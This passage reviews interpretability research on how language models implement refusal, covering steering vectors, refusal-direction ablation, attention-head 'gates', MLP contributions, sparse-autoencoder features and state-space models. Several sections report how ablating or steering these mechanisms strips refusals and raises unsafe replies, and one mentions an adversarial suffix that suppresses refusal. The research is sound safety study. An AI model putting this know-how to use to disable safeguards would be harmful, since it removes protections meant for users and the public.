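Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, studied how Gemma 2 9B words its refusals. They compared ordinary questions with harmful requests and with requests about the model itself, such as "What is your system prompt?" The model usually declines harmful requests by mentioning danger or illegality, and often deflects requests about itself by talking about being a language model.

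The two contrasts gave directions with a cosine similarity of 0.25 (an angle of about 75 degrees). The harmful-content direction had a similarity of 0.68 with the standard refusal direction, computed with the method of Arditi and colleagues, and the self-reference direction had a similarity of 0.24. About 46% of the harmful-content direction's squared length therefore lies along the standard direction ($0.68^2 \approx 0.46$). The researchers describe the standard direction as a mixture of category-specific parts. These angles come from only 10 prompts per category in a space of 3,584 dimensions, so they are rough estimates and weaker evidence than the behavioural tests.

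In one test, the researchers ablated 250 sparse autoencoder features associated with one of the directions. Removing the harmful-content features reduced refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 55% and left refusals of self-referential requests at 100%. Removing the self-reference features reduced refusals of self-referential requests from 100% to 35%, while the model still refused 95% of the harmful ones. Most of the lost self-reference refusals became softer deflections, so the ablation changed the model's phrasing more than its tendency to reveal anything.

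In the main experiment, the researchers tried to change the wording of refusals without changing the decision to refuse. They took the mean difference in activations between harmful and ordinary prompts and added it to the activations for 10 self-referential requests that the model already declined. The frequency of words and phrases such as "dangerous", "illegal" and "I cannot provide" rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens, compared with 1.13–2.16 when they added random vectors of the same size. The model still declined more than 80% of the requests. When asked for its safety guidelines, it now replied that it couldn't provide information that might be used to harm others.

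Adding the self-reference direction to harmful requests raised the frequency of phrases such as "as an AI" from 0.21 to 2.75 per 100 tokens. Khindkar and Povarova describe the harmful-content direction's effect as about ten times as large. By these figures, the harmful-content direction's increase was only about three times as large in absolute terms, and it was smaller in relative terms (fourfold against thirteenfold). The two word lists also differ in length and content, so the comparison does not establish which direction influences wording more.

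It is also unclear whether the harmful-content direction carries the vocabulary of safety refusals or makes the request look harmful to the model, which would then mention harm when it declines. The harmfulness direction from the previous section would be expected to have the second effect. Counting words cannot distinguish between the two.

### How different vectors can act alike

Such different directions can have the same effect because later layers may use only part of each vector. Suppose we add either $(1, 2, 0)$ or $(1, 0, 2)$ to a residual stream with three dimensions. The cosine similarity between these vectors is only 0.2, but if the later components that matter for refusal depend only on the first coordinate, both vectors affect refusal in the same way. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a related result for five semantic traits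 in two models, where vectors pointing in clearly different directions changed behaviour in the same way. It concludes that successful steering does not show what a vector represents.

Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, traced how steering works for refusal in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. They compared three steering vectors applied at the same layer. The first was a difference in mean activations, the second was trained to make example replies more likely, and the third was trained to favour one of two contrasting replies. The cosine similarities between the vectors were only 0.10 to 0.42.

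For each vector they ran the model on the same text with and without steering, and estimated how much every connection between components contributed to the difference. The most important connections form a circuit. To check a circuit $C$, they steered the model but held all other connections at their unsteered values, and calculated

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

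where $m$ is the logit of the steered model's next token minus the logit of the unsteered model's next token. $M$ stands for the whole model under steering and $\varnothing$ for the unsteered model. A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit reproduces the full effect. For the mean difference, about 10% of the connections reached 0.85 in Gemma, 11% in Llama and 8% in Qwen3 8B.

The circuits for the three vectors overlapped by about 90% or more, measured as a share of the smaller circuit. Two random circuits that each contained 10% of the connections would overlap by about 10%. The circuit found with the mean difference also largely reproduced the effects of the trained vectors, and vice versa. Random circuits twice as large scored less than 0.1.

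Next, the researchers tested which parts of the computation the effect depended on. An attention head computes scores that determine which positions it draws from and values that determine what it copies from them. The researchers steered each model with the mean difference and either held one of these at its unsteered level or removed the steering vector from one kind of input.

| Change during steering | Average loss of the steering effect |
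|---|---|
| Attention scores held at unsteered levels | 8.83% |
| Attention values held at unsteered levels | 64.00% |
| Steering vector removed from the inputs to attention values | 47.00% |
| Steering vector removed from the inputs to MLPs | 45.17% |

Steering thus works mainly by changing what the heads copy and what the MLPs compute, with little change in where the heads look. A short calculation helps to explain why. The researchers added the same vector $s$ at every token position. If a head gives position $j$ the weight $A_j$ and the matrix $W$ turns what it reads into what it writes, then, leaving out normalisation, its output is

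$$\sum_j A_j (h_j + s)W = \sum_j A_j h_j W + sW$$

because the weights add up to 1. The extra term $sW$ is the same wherever the head looks. In Gemma, one head converted all three steering vectors into outputs that favoured words related to "forbidding", even though one of the vectors had no readable meaning when the researchers decoded it directly.

Cheng and colleagues could set 85–96% of a vector's entries to zero, depending on the model, and keep most of its effect. The remaining entries overlapped more between the three vectors than chance would predict. This resembles the example with three coordinates, in which the vectors differ mostly in parts that have little influence on refusal.

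The results suggest that these three vectors act through a common route rather than separate mechanisms. They do not cover the cones or the representationally independent directions, and they come from only one steering layer per model. The calculation also suggests that steering differs from ordinary refusal. When a user types "How do I break into a house?", the relevant information starts at particular words, and a head has to attend to those words to copy it. Steering adds the signal at every position, so the heads do not have to attend to particular words to get it. A circuit that transmits a steering vector could therefore lack some of the parts that normally detect a harmful request.

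### Steering and the model's own mechanism

Steering can also produce refusal through a mechanism the model does not normally use. A large enough change to the activations may affect components that would stay inactive on any ordinary prompt. The experiment would then show one way to cause refusal, but not how the model normally arrives at it.

Other kinds of steering give reason to take this possibility seriously. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, studied two tasks unrelated to refusal, one in a Qwen model and one in a Llama model. They compared their steering vectors with the natural change in activations between the original behaviour and the intended one. The effective vectors were 77 and 26 times as long as the median natural change. When scaled down to a natural length, the vectors had almost no effect.

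*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves more generally that steering almost always produces internal states that no prompt can produce. This is a weaker objection to steering experiments than it sounds, because prompts consist of discrete tokens. The states they can reach are therefore isolated points, and even a tiny change usually lands between them. Conclusions about the mechanism depend on whether a steered state is close enough to a natural one for later layers to process it the same way, and the proof leaves that open.

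*Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) proposes that natural activations lie in separate regions, and that successive layers pull a slightly altered activation back towards its own region. If so, steering changes behaviour when it pushes the activation into another region. The model would then be in a fairly natural state even after a large push, so the size of a push would be an imperfect guide to how unnatural its effects are.

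There is evidence that more modest changes can work for refusal. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) measured steering strength in multiples of the average shift in each model's own activations at the boundary between prompt and reply. Adding 1.5 times this shift raised the refusal rate by 4 to 39 percentage points in eight models, and adding half that amount always had a smaller effect in the same direction. Random vectors of equal length changed the rate by at most 2 points. In Qwen3.5 4B, even half of the fitted shift changed the refusal rate by about 8 points in either direction. Steering refusal therefore does not require the extreme strengths that Shih and colleagues needed for their tasks, although 1.5 times the average shift is still more than a typical prompt produces.

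*Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, October 2026) proposes a way to distinguish whether a direction can steer behaviour from whether the model relies on it. The method uses only values that the direction takes on real prompts. Installation copies the value from a prompt that shows the behaviour into a matched prompt that doesn't, and removal does the reverse. Each effect is then divided by the natural difference in behaviour between the prompts. Suppose a model refuses 80% of one group of prompts and 20% of another. If installation raises the lower rate to 50%, it scores 30/60, or 0.5. If removal lowers the higher rate to 74%, it scores 6/60, or 0.1. In that case, the direction can produce much of the behaviour, but the model hardly depends on its value at that location.

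A third test, called rescue, disrupts the model at an earlier layer, restores the direction's natural value at a later one, and measures how much of the behaviour returns. Rescue can sometimes detect a direction that removal misses because other components carry the same information. All three tests gave high scores for a set of features that help a small model choose between "is" and "are". Installation and removal each accounted for about 0.95 of the natural difference, and rescue restored 0.88 of the lost effect.

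Che and Li mainly studied directions for knowledge refusals, but they included a refusal direction in Gemma 2 2B as a check. They fitted it to pairs of prompts that differed only in the instruction to answer or refuse, then tested it on 100 other prompts.

| Change to the refusal direction | Location | Change in refusal rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Set to its average for refusals | One layer, last prompt token | +29 points (18 to 39) |
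| Set to its average for answers | One layer, last prompt token | −6 points (−11 to −2) |
| Set to zero | One layer, last prompt token | −5 points (−10 to −1) |
| Ablated | All layers and token positions | −45 points (−55 to −35) |

Setting the direction to a natural value at one location caused many refusals, so it doesn't need an unnaturally large value to cause refusal. Removing the direction at the same location prevented only a few. One explanation is that the model holds the same information at other tokens and layers, and ablating the direction everywhere removes all the copies. The other is that ablating it everywhere disturbs the model in ways that no ordinary prompt would, so the 45 points overstate how much refusal normally depends on the direction.

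The check has its own limits, since a model that refuses because the prompt tells it to may not use the same process as one that refuses to explain burglary. Che and Li also report these effects in percentage points instead of dividing them by the natural difference, so the figures can't be compared directly with the 0.95 for "is" and "are".

Arditi and colleagues also tested the refusal direction by changing the prompt instead of the activations. They studied one string of characters that stops Qwen 1.8B from refusing when added after a harmful request. The string lowered the last token's activation along the refusal direction to about the level seen with harmless requests, while a random string of the same length left it high. Activation along the direction therefore tracks refusal when only the text changes, but this does not show that the drop caused the model to answer. A more direct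 test would give the model harmful requests and set the activation along the direction to its average for harmless ones at every layer and token. If refusals still fell sharply, the large effect of ablation could not be due to the unnatural value of zero.

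## Tracing refusal through attention heads

Steering can show that a direction affects refusal, but it doesn't identify the components that write to that direction in an ordinary run. Attention heads are likely candidates because they bring information about the request to the decision position. Researchers often begin with the heads that contribute most to the refusal at the output, but the refusal may start in other heads.

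Suppose an early head responds to "break into" and adds 0.1 to the score of a refusal relative to an answer. Five later heads pick up its signal, and each adds 1. The early head directly contributes only about 2% of the total 5.1, but removing it eliminates the whole effect because the later heads lose their signal. If the later heads got half of their effect from other sources, removing the early head would lower the score by 0.1 + 2.5 = 2.6, still about half of the total. The inhibition heads in the name-completion task influence the output indirectly in this way.

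### Four tests in Qwen3-8B

Frank used four methods in turn to look for such a head in Qwen3-8B. The prompts came in pairs, such as "What happened at Tiananmen Square in 1989?" and "What happened at the Berlin Wall in 1989?" One prompt in each pair concerned a topic that is politically sensitive in China, so these tests are about censorship rather than refusals to help with a crime. The first search used 24 pairs, and later tests used 120.

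Output attribution measures how much each head directly favours a refusal over an answer. Leaving out a rescaling step, the score of head $h$ is

$$\Delta_h = \left(x_h^{\text{sensitive}} - x_h^{\text{control}}\right) \cdot d, \qquad d = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R} u_r - u_a$$

where $x_h$ is the vector the head adds at the last prompt token, and $u_t$ is the vector that turns the final state into the logit of token $t$. The set $R$ contains refusal tokens, and $a$ is the first meaningful token of the model's reply to the control prompt. The top head of 1,152 in the first search was in the last layer. Head 17 of layer 17, the eventual candidate for the starting point, ranked 149th with 24 pairs and 292nd with 120. Under four closely related definitions of $d$ it ranked between 277th and 314th, so its low position does not depend on the exact choice of tokens.

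Frank's next method, directional intervention, changes a head's activation and measures the effect on the model's predictions. The model first wrote a short reply to the control prompt. Frank then measured how unlikely that reply was after the sensitive prompt and after the control prompt, using its average negative log-probability per token, $\ell$. For each candidate head, Frank found the part of its activation that writes along the direction separating sensitive from control prompts, and subtracted five times that part, which reverses it. Heads in layers 22 and 23 had the largest effects. The strongest, head 7 of layer 22, closed 8.8% of the gap in $\ell$ between the two prompts, while head 17 of layer 17 came sixth with 1.8%.

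The ten highest-ranked heads then went through activation patching. With $s$ for the sensitive prompt, $c$ for the control and $h \leftarrow c$ for a run in which head $h$ has its activation from the control prompt, the two scores are

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\ell(s) - \ell(s,\, h \leftarrow c)}{\ell(s) - \ell(c)}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{\ell(c,\, h \leftarrow s) - \ell(c)}{\ell(s) - \ell(c)}$$

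with each term averaged over the pairs. Head 17 of layer 17 had the strongest combination, at 1.13% and 0.34%. When Frank flipped the signs of the measured effects at random 10,000 times, none of the ten heads ever matched it, so the effect is very unlikely to be noise. It is still only the best of ten, because Frank did not patch the other 1,142 heads.

The measure also does not cleanly separate refusal from topic. A reply about the Berlin Wall is a poor fit for a question about Tiananmen Square, even in a model that never refuses. A head that only copied the topic to later positions could therefore score well on both necessity and sufficiency.

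In the last test, knockout, Frank set the head's output to zero and repeated the output attribution for six later heads. Five of them contributed less, with 95% intervals for the change entirely below zero. In a smaller check on 20 pairs, removing this head reduced the later heads' contributions by 10.5% on average, compared with 3.9% for ten random heads at similar depths.

Frank calls head 17 of layer 17 a gate and the later heads amplifiers, and the attention patterns fit this account. The gate attends mostly to the sensitive word on sensitive prompts and to punctuation on control prompts. The amplifiers attend mainly to formatting and position tokens, so they seem to work on a signal that has already moved from the sensitive word to other positions. By contrast, Cheng and colleagues found that where heads attended hardly mattered for steering.

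But Qwen3-8B seldom refuses these prompts outright. An automated check found refusals for 9 of the 120 sensitive prompts, and two human raters counted 22 and 44. Most of the measurements therefore come from prompts the model answers in some form, and the gate may have more to do with censored topics in general than with refusal.

### Phi, Gemma and larger models

Frank repeated the four tests in Microsoft's Phi-4-mini and Google's Gemma 2 2B. In both, the proposed gate was also the strongest head under directional intervention.

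| Model | Proposed gate | Necessity | Sufficiency | Later heads weakened by knockout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Layer 17, head 17 | 1.13% | 0.34% | 5 of 6 |
| Phi-4-mini | Layer 13, head 7 | 3.37% | 3.31% | 3 of 5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Layer 13, head 2 | 8.45% | 1.34% | 2 of 3 |

In each model, one later head contributed more to refusal after the knockout. In Phi it was head 13 of layer 16, which Frank elsewhere describes as the top amplifier. Such a head may be making up for the missing gate. Or it may normally work against the gate's signal and have less to oppose once the gate is gone, much as the copy-suppression head in GPT-2 Small has less to suppress when the copying heads are disabled. Only the second explanation would involve one component inhibiting another, and we can't determine from the attribution scores which explanation is right.

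Frank screened nine more models with up to 72 billion parameters but did not run the knockout test on them. The best candidates had necessity scores between 1.0% and 4.7%. The screen doesn't always find a possible gate. In Qwen2.5 72B, it selected a head in the last layer, which has no later heads to trigger. In all four families with a smaller and a larger model, the strongest effect of a directional intervention on a single head was weaker in the larger model. The drop was large in three families and modest in Qwen3.

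### From internal scores to replies

An attention head can alter internal scores without changing what the model writes. Frank tested this in Phi with harmful requests, first using automated labels and later human ones.

| Heads altered in Phi-4-mini | Refusals, automated labels | Refusals, human labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 of 30 | 33 of 33 |
| Gate only | 30 of 30 | 32 of 33 |
| Group in layer 13 | 28 of 30 | 30 of 33 |
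| Group in layer 16 | not reported | 30 of 33 |
| Ten heads across layers | not reported | 8 of 33 |
| 26 heads across layers | 18 of 30 | 14 of 33 |

Phi kept refusing without its gate, but not after changes to heads in several layers at once. The interval for the gate alone includes a drop of up to 15 percentage points, so the gate may have some effect that 33 prompts are too few to detect. Changing the ten-head group had a larger effect than changing the 26-head group, though with samples this small the difference could be chance. The human labels are fairly reliable, since two raters who did not know which heads Frank had altered agreed on 194 of 198 replies. Frank chose those replies from a set of 720 after the experiment, without looking at their text or labels.

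In Gemma, even intervening on all the selected groups of heads lowered refusals only from 30 to 29 out of 30. The knockout had weakened later heads in that model too, so the dependence of later heads on earlier ones does not reliably predict how much a reply will change.

Phi's gate did better in a test of sufficiency. When Frank wrote harmful requests in a letter-substitution code, the model mostly treated them as puzzles and refused none of the 120. Frank then copied the gate's activation from the plain version of each request into the coded run, and an automated check labelled 58 replies as refusals. No human checked those labels, and the same procedure produced no refusals in Qwen. The result still suggests that a head can help start a refusal when other signals are missing, even though the model can refuse without it.

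*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) also found that patching single heads had little effect. Each patch replaced one head's activations at the last prompt token with activations from prompts the model answered. The most effective heads reversed 3 of 49 refusals of harmless requests, and none reversed any of the 10 refusals of harmful requests.

### The distributed write in OLMo-3

Refusal looks much less sparse in OLMo-3 7B. Reblitz-Richardson calculated how much each head and MLP contributed to the refusal direction at the decision position in layer 16. OLMo-3 rescales the combined output of its attention heads before adding it to the residual stream. The estimated contributions added up to almost exactly the true total when the calculation included this rescaling, but to about three times the total when it didn't.

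Head 23 of layer 16 supplied the most, 11.7% of the heads' contribution specific to the refusal direction. The top ten heads supplied 45%, and the top 67 supplied 80%. MLPs contributed 38% of the total write at this position. The write was also distributed in Llama 3.1 8B, where MLPs contributed 30%.

The top ten heads were in layers 11 to 16. Nine wrote towards refusal, and one, head 15 of layer 15, wrote against it. None of the ten simply copied the harmfulness direction or clearly carried moral content, which fits the earlier finding that much of the input to the refusal decision remains unidentified. The head that wrote most strongly put 74% of its attention on instruction tokens, while another attended almost entirely to the template.

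### Whether one trigger can drive many writers

A few heads could trigger a refusal that many others write. In the opening example, one head starts the refusal and five others do nearly all the writing. The OLMo-3 attribution can't rule out such a trigger, because it only measures how much each component writes along the refusal direction. An early head that writes little there but activates dozens of others would rank low. The attribution also stops at layer 16, so it leaves out any later amplifiers. Researchers could test for a trigger by removing early heads in OLMo-3 one at a time and checking whether the 67 writers then write less along the refusal direction.

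"Trigger" is a more doubtful description of what Frank found. Removing the trigger in the example eliminates the refusal, whereas removing Qwen's gate reduced the later heads' contributions by about a tenth, and removing Phi's gate left nearly every refusal in place. Those results fit the gate being one input among several at least as well as they fit it being a switch that sets off the later heads.

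Larger groups of heads have stronger effects. In *From Detection to Refusal*, Chu, Sun and Weng (2026) used pairs of prompts that differ in one word, such as "bomb" versus "model". They identified detection heads, which attend more to the harmful word than to its replacement, and refusal heads, whose output during the reply lies along the difference between activations for refusals and for answers. They then swapped only the detection heads' outputs between the two prompts and measured how much the refusal heads responded.

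In five of the six models Chu and colleagues tested, replacing the detection heads' activations on the harmful prompt with those from the neutral prompt closed 19.5–34.6% of the gap in the refusal heads' contribution. The reverse swap closed 39.4–70.6%. We would expect this asymmetry if several routes carry the same signal. The gates in Qwen and Gemma had the opposite asymmetry, with necessity above sufficiency, although Frank measured the likelihood of a reply rather than the activity of later heads. In the sixth model, Llama 3 8B, the two swaps closed only 0.7% and 18.2% of the gap, which suggests that its refusal heads depend much less on these detection heads.

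Much of the later writing may also be the work of MLPs. Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, studied 18 instruct models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. They converted the residual stream into logits before and after each attention or MLP block, and calculated

$$E = \log \sum_{r \in R} e^{z_r} - \log \sum_{k \in K} e^{z_k}$$

where $R$ is a set of refusal tokens and $K$ a set of tokens that suggest compliance. A block writes towards refusal if it raises $E$, and the researchers compared this change between harmful and harmless prompts. The MLPs' net contribution was larger than that of attention in all 18 models, and came mostly from late layers. The attention blocks' contributions largely cancelled out, with those against refusal about 1.2 times as large as those in favour. In reasoning models, *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) links a small set of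 heads that work against refusal to a drop in refusal at the end of the chain of thought.

Weng and colleagues also tested whether the two kinds of block are connected. Patching early attention shifted $E$ at the output, and resetting the later MLP updates to their original values removed much more of that shift than resetting later attention did. This supports a route from attention to many downstream writers, but those writers are mainly MLPs rather than Frank's amplifier heads. The measure may favour late blocks because it treats every intermediate state as the final one. An early head that writes in a form only later layers can use would score low.

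Experiments with model weights also point to MLPs. In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) copied weights from safety-trained models into matching models without that training, and tested them on harmful prompts that only the safety-trained model refused. Copying the MLP weights restored at least 2.7 times as many refusals as copying the attention weights. In the pair based on Llama 3.1 8B, copying MLP weights restored 17 refusals on one set of 30 prompts, while copying attention weights restored none. MLPs in that model contain about four times as many weights as attention does, which may explain part of the difference. The recipient model may also have usable detection heads already, in which case copying attention weights would add little even if refusal depends on those heads.

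The balance can also depend on training. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained the same Llama 3.1 8B base model in several ways. After ordinary fine-tuning on example replies, an attention head had the largest effect on refusal, and that effect was negative. After training on replies with written-out reasoning, the MLP in the last layer had the largest effect. A map of heads from one model may therefore not apply to another with the same architecture.

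### Redundancy across layers

Refusal also doesn't seem to depend on a single layer. A replication of the single-direction experiment in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct computed the mean difference between harmful and harmless prompts separately for each of the 32 layers. The direction from layer 12 was the most effective, and ablating it at every layer stopped refusals. Ablating each layer's own direction instead also stopped them, even when layer 12 was left out. In all three cases, stock refusal phrases remained in only 2–3% of replies.

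This shows that intervening at layer 12 is not necessary to stop refusals. It is weaker evidence that the layers hold independent copies of the signal. Layer 13 receives everything that layer 12 has written, so an ablation there can remove the same information one step later if the two layers' directions are similar. All three procedures also came close to the maximum possible effect, which would hide differences between them. However, ablating the layer-12 direction everywhere lowered the model's scores for refusal tokens the most. That direction may summarise the signal particularly well without layer 12 being essential.

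Changing only one layer is a better test of whether that layer is essential. Reblitz-Richardson ablated the refusal direction only in layer 16 of OLMo-3 and gave the model 100 harmful requests. Refusals rose from 62 to 78, because 33 answers became refusals and 17 refusals became answers. None of five random directions changed any decisions when ablated. The refusal direction at this layer clearly affects the outcome, but the model can still refuse without it. Refusals may have increased because setting a negative value along the direction to zero pushes the model towards refusal.

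Zong and colleagues added safety-trained MLP weights in blocks of four layers, at each step choosing the block that restored the most refusals. Layers 8–11 were chosen first in all six searches, which covered two model pairs and three sets of prompts. In five of the searches, adding further blocks sometimes reduced the number of refusals. A layer's contribution therefore depends on which other layers have changed, so ranking layers by testing them one at a time may not predict their combined effect.

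### Refusal without attention heads

Some language models have no attention heads at all, and they refuse harmful requests too. A state-space model such as Falcon-Mamba 7B carries information from token to token in a running memory. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, describe its update as

$$h_t = e^{\Delta_t A}\, h_{t-1} + (\Delta_t B_t)\, x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t + D x_t$$

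where $x_t$ is the input at token $t$, $h_t$ is the memory and $y_t$ is what the block adds to the residual stream. The step size $\Delta_t$ controls how much the current token changes the memory. For the burglary question, the memory would have to carry information about "break" forward to the decision position.

The researchers computed a refusal direction in Llama 3.1 8B from the difference between harmful and harmless prompts. They fitted a rotation that aligned Llama's activations with another model's on the same prompts, and used it to transfer the direction to that model. They then removed the direction and measured how often the model gave unsafe replies to harmful requests. The other models included Zamba2, which combines Mamba blocks with attention, and RWKV-6, which uses a different kind of recurrence.

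| Model and location | Unsafe replies, unchanged | Transferred direction removed | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-Mamba, block output | 10.5% | 44.0% | 9.0% |
| RWKV-6, recurrent output | 3.0% | 54.7% | 32.3% |
| Zamba2, Mamba output | 8.9% | 93.3% | 22.8% |
| Zamba2, attention output | 8.9% | 16.7% | 8.9% |

In Falcon-Mamba, the transferred direction had about the same effect as the model's own direction (44.0% against 41.5%). The evidence is weaker for RWKV-6, where removing a random direction also caused many unsafe replies. In Zamba2, the effect was much larger at the Mamba blocks than at the attention blocks. Refusal in this model evidently doesn't depend mainly on attention, although Zamba2 applies attention only every few layers, so there is less of it to change.

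Bosco and Srinivasan conclude that the architectures share one representation of refusal, differing only by a rotation. A more modest reading is that all these models separate harmful from harmless prompts and use something correlated with that difference when they refuse. The rotation was fitted to matching prompts, so it would tend to align any large difference between harmful and harmless prompts. The transferred harm probe failed when the rotation was fitted to mismatched prompts. This shows that the transfer depends on matching the prompts, but not how detailed the shared representation is.

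The researchers also argue for estimating the direction from each layer's output before that output joins the residual stream. In Falcon-Mamba, steering with such a direction reduced the success rate of one type of attack to 6%, whether they added it to the block output or to the residual stream. At the same strength, a direction estimated in the residual stream produced degenerate text, though it worked over a narrow range of lower strengths. Residual-stream directions also control refusal in many transformers, so the advantage of using the layer's own output may be mostly practical.

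In Falcon-Mamba's blocks, a probe could distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones almost as well using the step size $\Delta_t$ as using the block output. On prompts matched for wording, it ranked a harmful prompt above a harmless one 95% of the time using the step size and 99% using the output. But holding the step size constant did not change refusal.

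## Tracing refusal through neurons and learned features

Weng and colleagues found that MLPs contribute more to refusal than attention does. But an MLP block contains thousands of neurons, and this result doesn't show which of them matter or what they respond to. To find out, some researchers study the neurons directly. Others train a second network to represent the model's activations as features that are easier to interpret, then trace refusal through those features.

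### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder learns to copy a model's activations using only a few active units at a time. Leaving out constant terms, it computes

$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}\,h), \qquad \hat h = \sum_j z_j d_j$$

where $h$ is a residual stream vector and $\hat h$ is the copy. The encoder $W_{\text{enc}}$ gives every feature a score, and $f$ sets most of the scores to zero. Each remaining feature $j$ adds its own vector $d_j$ to the copy, scaled by its activation $z_j$. Researchers then look at the texts on which a feature is most active, or have a language model do so, and give it a label such as "infectious disease".

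In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, Li (2026) used public autoencoders for the small model Pythia-70M. Each has 32,768 features and keeps only the 16 highest-scoring ones at each token position. At the two layers Li studied most, the autoencoders' copies of the activations missed 12.5% and 14.8% of the variance.

To ablate features without also losing whatever the copy misses, researchers can subtract only the chosen features' contributions from the original vector:

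$$h' = h - \sum_{j \in S} z_j d_j$$

Here $S$ is the set of ablated features. *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (Prakash, Yeo and colleagues, 2025) used an equivalent formula to study refusal. An inactive feature has $z_j = 0$, so including it in $S$ should make no difference.

### The case for neurons

Sparse autoencoders became popular because many neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation was that a network has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it packs several into each. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) showed that an autoencoder could extract many interpretable features from a one-layer transformer.

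Learned features can depend on the training run that produced them. Prakash and colleagues cite a finding that autoencoders trained from different random starting points share only about 30% of their features. Neurons avoid this problem because they are part of the model itself and don't require a second training run. A single learned feature may also miss some information. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* points out that some information lies along curves in activation space, while a feature corresponds to a straight line and may capture only part of a curve.

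In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that neurons are much easier to interpret than most researchers had thought. One well-known neuron in an image model fires for both cat faces and the fronts of cars, which looked like an arbitrary combination. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V-shaped contour, since it also fires for fox faces and V-shaped flames. A gated neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and these two signs, called poles, have opposite effects. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function and 7% have two related ones, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. Cammarata calls this audit preliminary and the essay a working hypothesis.

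It is also unclear how much has changed. In 2023, Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a sample of 500 neurons. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, warns that the 1.7% figure and the later 90% figure are not directly comparable. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and doubts that such labels can guarantee a complete picture. Even if every neuron had exactly one function, refusal could still involve many neurons.

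### Features upstream of the refusal direction

The single-direction experiments showed that a refusal direction affects replies, but not what makes a model write along it. Lee, Breck and Arditi, in *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, looked for the causes in Gemma 2 2B. They measured refusal as the projection $m$ of the residual stream onto the refusal direction $\hat r$ at the last prompt token in layer 15. They then calculated how strongly $m$ would respond if a feature in layer 5 became slightly more active at every prompt token:

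$$m = \hat r \cdot h_{\text{last}}^{(15)}, \qquad s_j = \sum_i d_j \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial h_i^{(5)}}$$

The sum runs over the prompt tokens $i$. A feature with a high $s_j$ pushes the model towards refusal, and one with a negative $s_j$ pushes it away.

The researchers wrote three requests that the model answered but that it could conceivably have taken the wrong way.

| Request | Some of the highest-scoring features |
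|---|---|
| A strategy for hugging a person | Sexual content, sexual violence, domination |
| A lab experiment on a new bacterium | Death, infectious disease, apocalypse |
| Getting a client to pay for a service | Scam, fake, hiding |

Adding such a feature to the prompt tokens, usually at its highest recorded activation, made the model refuse. For example, with the "scam" feature active, it declined to explain how to scam people, although the user had asked about an ordinary payment. Random features had a smaller effect on $m$. For the hugging request, the features with the most negative scores had innocent meanings such as "social gesture" and "farewell".

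The experiment shows that making a request look harmful in an early layer is enough to cause a refusal, at least for requests near the borderline. It doesn't show which features cause refusals in ordinary use, because the model had answered all three requests. Lee, Breck and Arditi suspect their method would work less well on requests the model already refuses, where $m$ may be close to its maximum. They also chose layer 5 arbitrarily.

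The wording of the refusals is weaker evidence than it looks because, as one commenter on the post argued, a model may begin to refuse and only then produce a reason. In the payment example, steering along the refusal direction itself also led the model to give a specific reason, warning of fraud and extortion.

### Attribution graphs

A gradient from layer 5 to layer 15 skips everything in between. An attribution graph fills in the steps for one prompt. Its nodes are the features active on that prompt, and each edge estimates how much an earlier feature contributes to a later one:

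$$A_{i \to j} = z_i\,\frac{\partial p_j}{\partial z_i}$$

where $p_j$ is the later feature's score before the autoencoder decides which features to keep. Suppose that in the burglary question a "break into" feature has an activation of 2, and each unit of it raises the score of a "harmful request" feature by 0.4. The edge between them is then 0.8. Derivatives only describe small changes, so researchers check the important edges by changing the features in the real model.

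Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used this approach on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model from Anthropic, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They found evidence of a general "harmful request" feature that combines features for particular kinds of harmful request. The specific features appear to come from pretraining, while the general one forms during fine-tuning.

This arrangement fits the results from Gemma, where features as different as "scam" and "infectious disease" could each lead to refusal. It might also explain why Joad and colleagues found directions for different refusal categories that pointed different ways but had similar effects. Intervening on any of the specific features could affect refusal through the general one. The evidence from Claude is limited because each graph describes a single prompt. Anthropic's method also holds the attention patterns fixed,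 so a graph can show what a head copied from "break" but not why the head attended to that word.

### Harm detectors that cannot trigger a refusal

In another model, detecting harm doesn't seem to be enough to cause refusal. COAI Research's *How Models Say No* (2026) describes experiments on GPT-OSS 20B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer has several alternative feed-forward blocks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. The researchers trained transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but learn to reproduce what a feed-forward block computes from its input. Removing the transcoder features that were active only on harmful prompts eliminated refusals, but adding them to harmless prompts had no effect, even at high strength.

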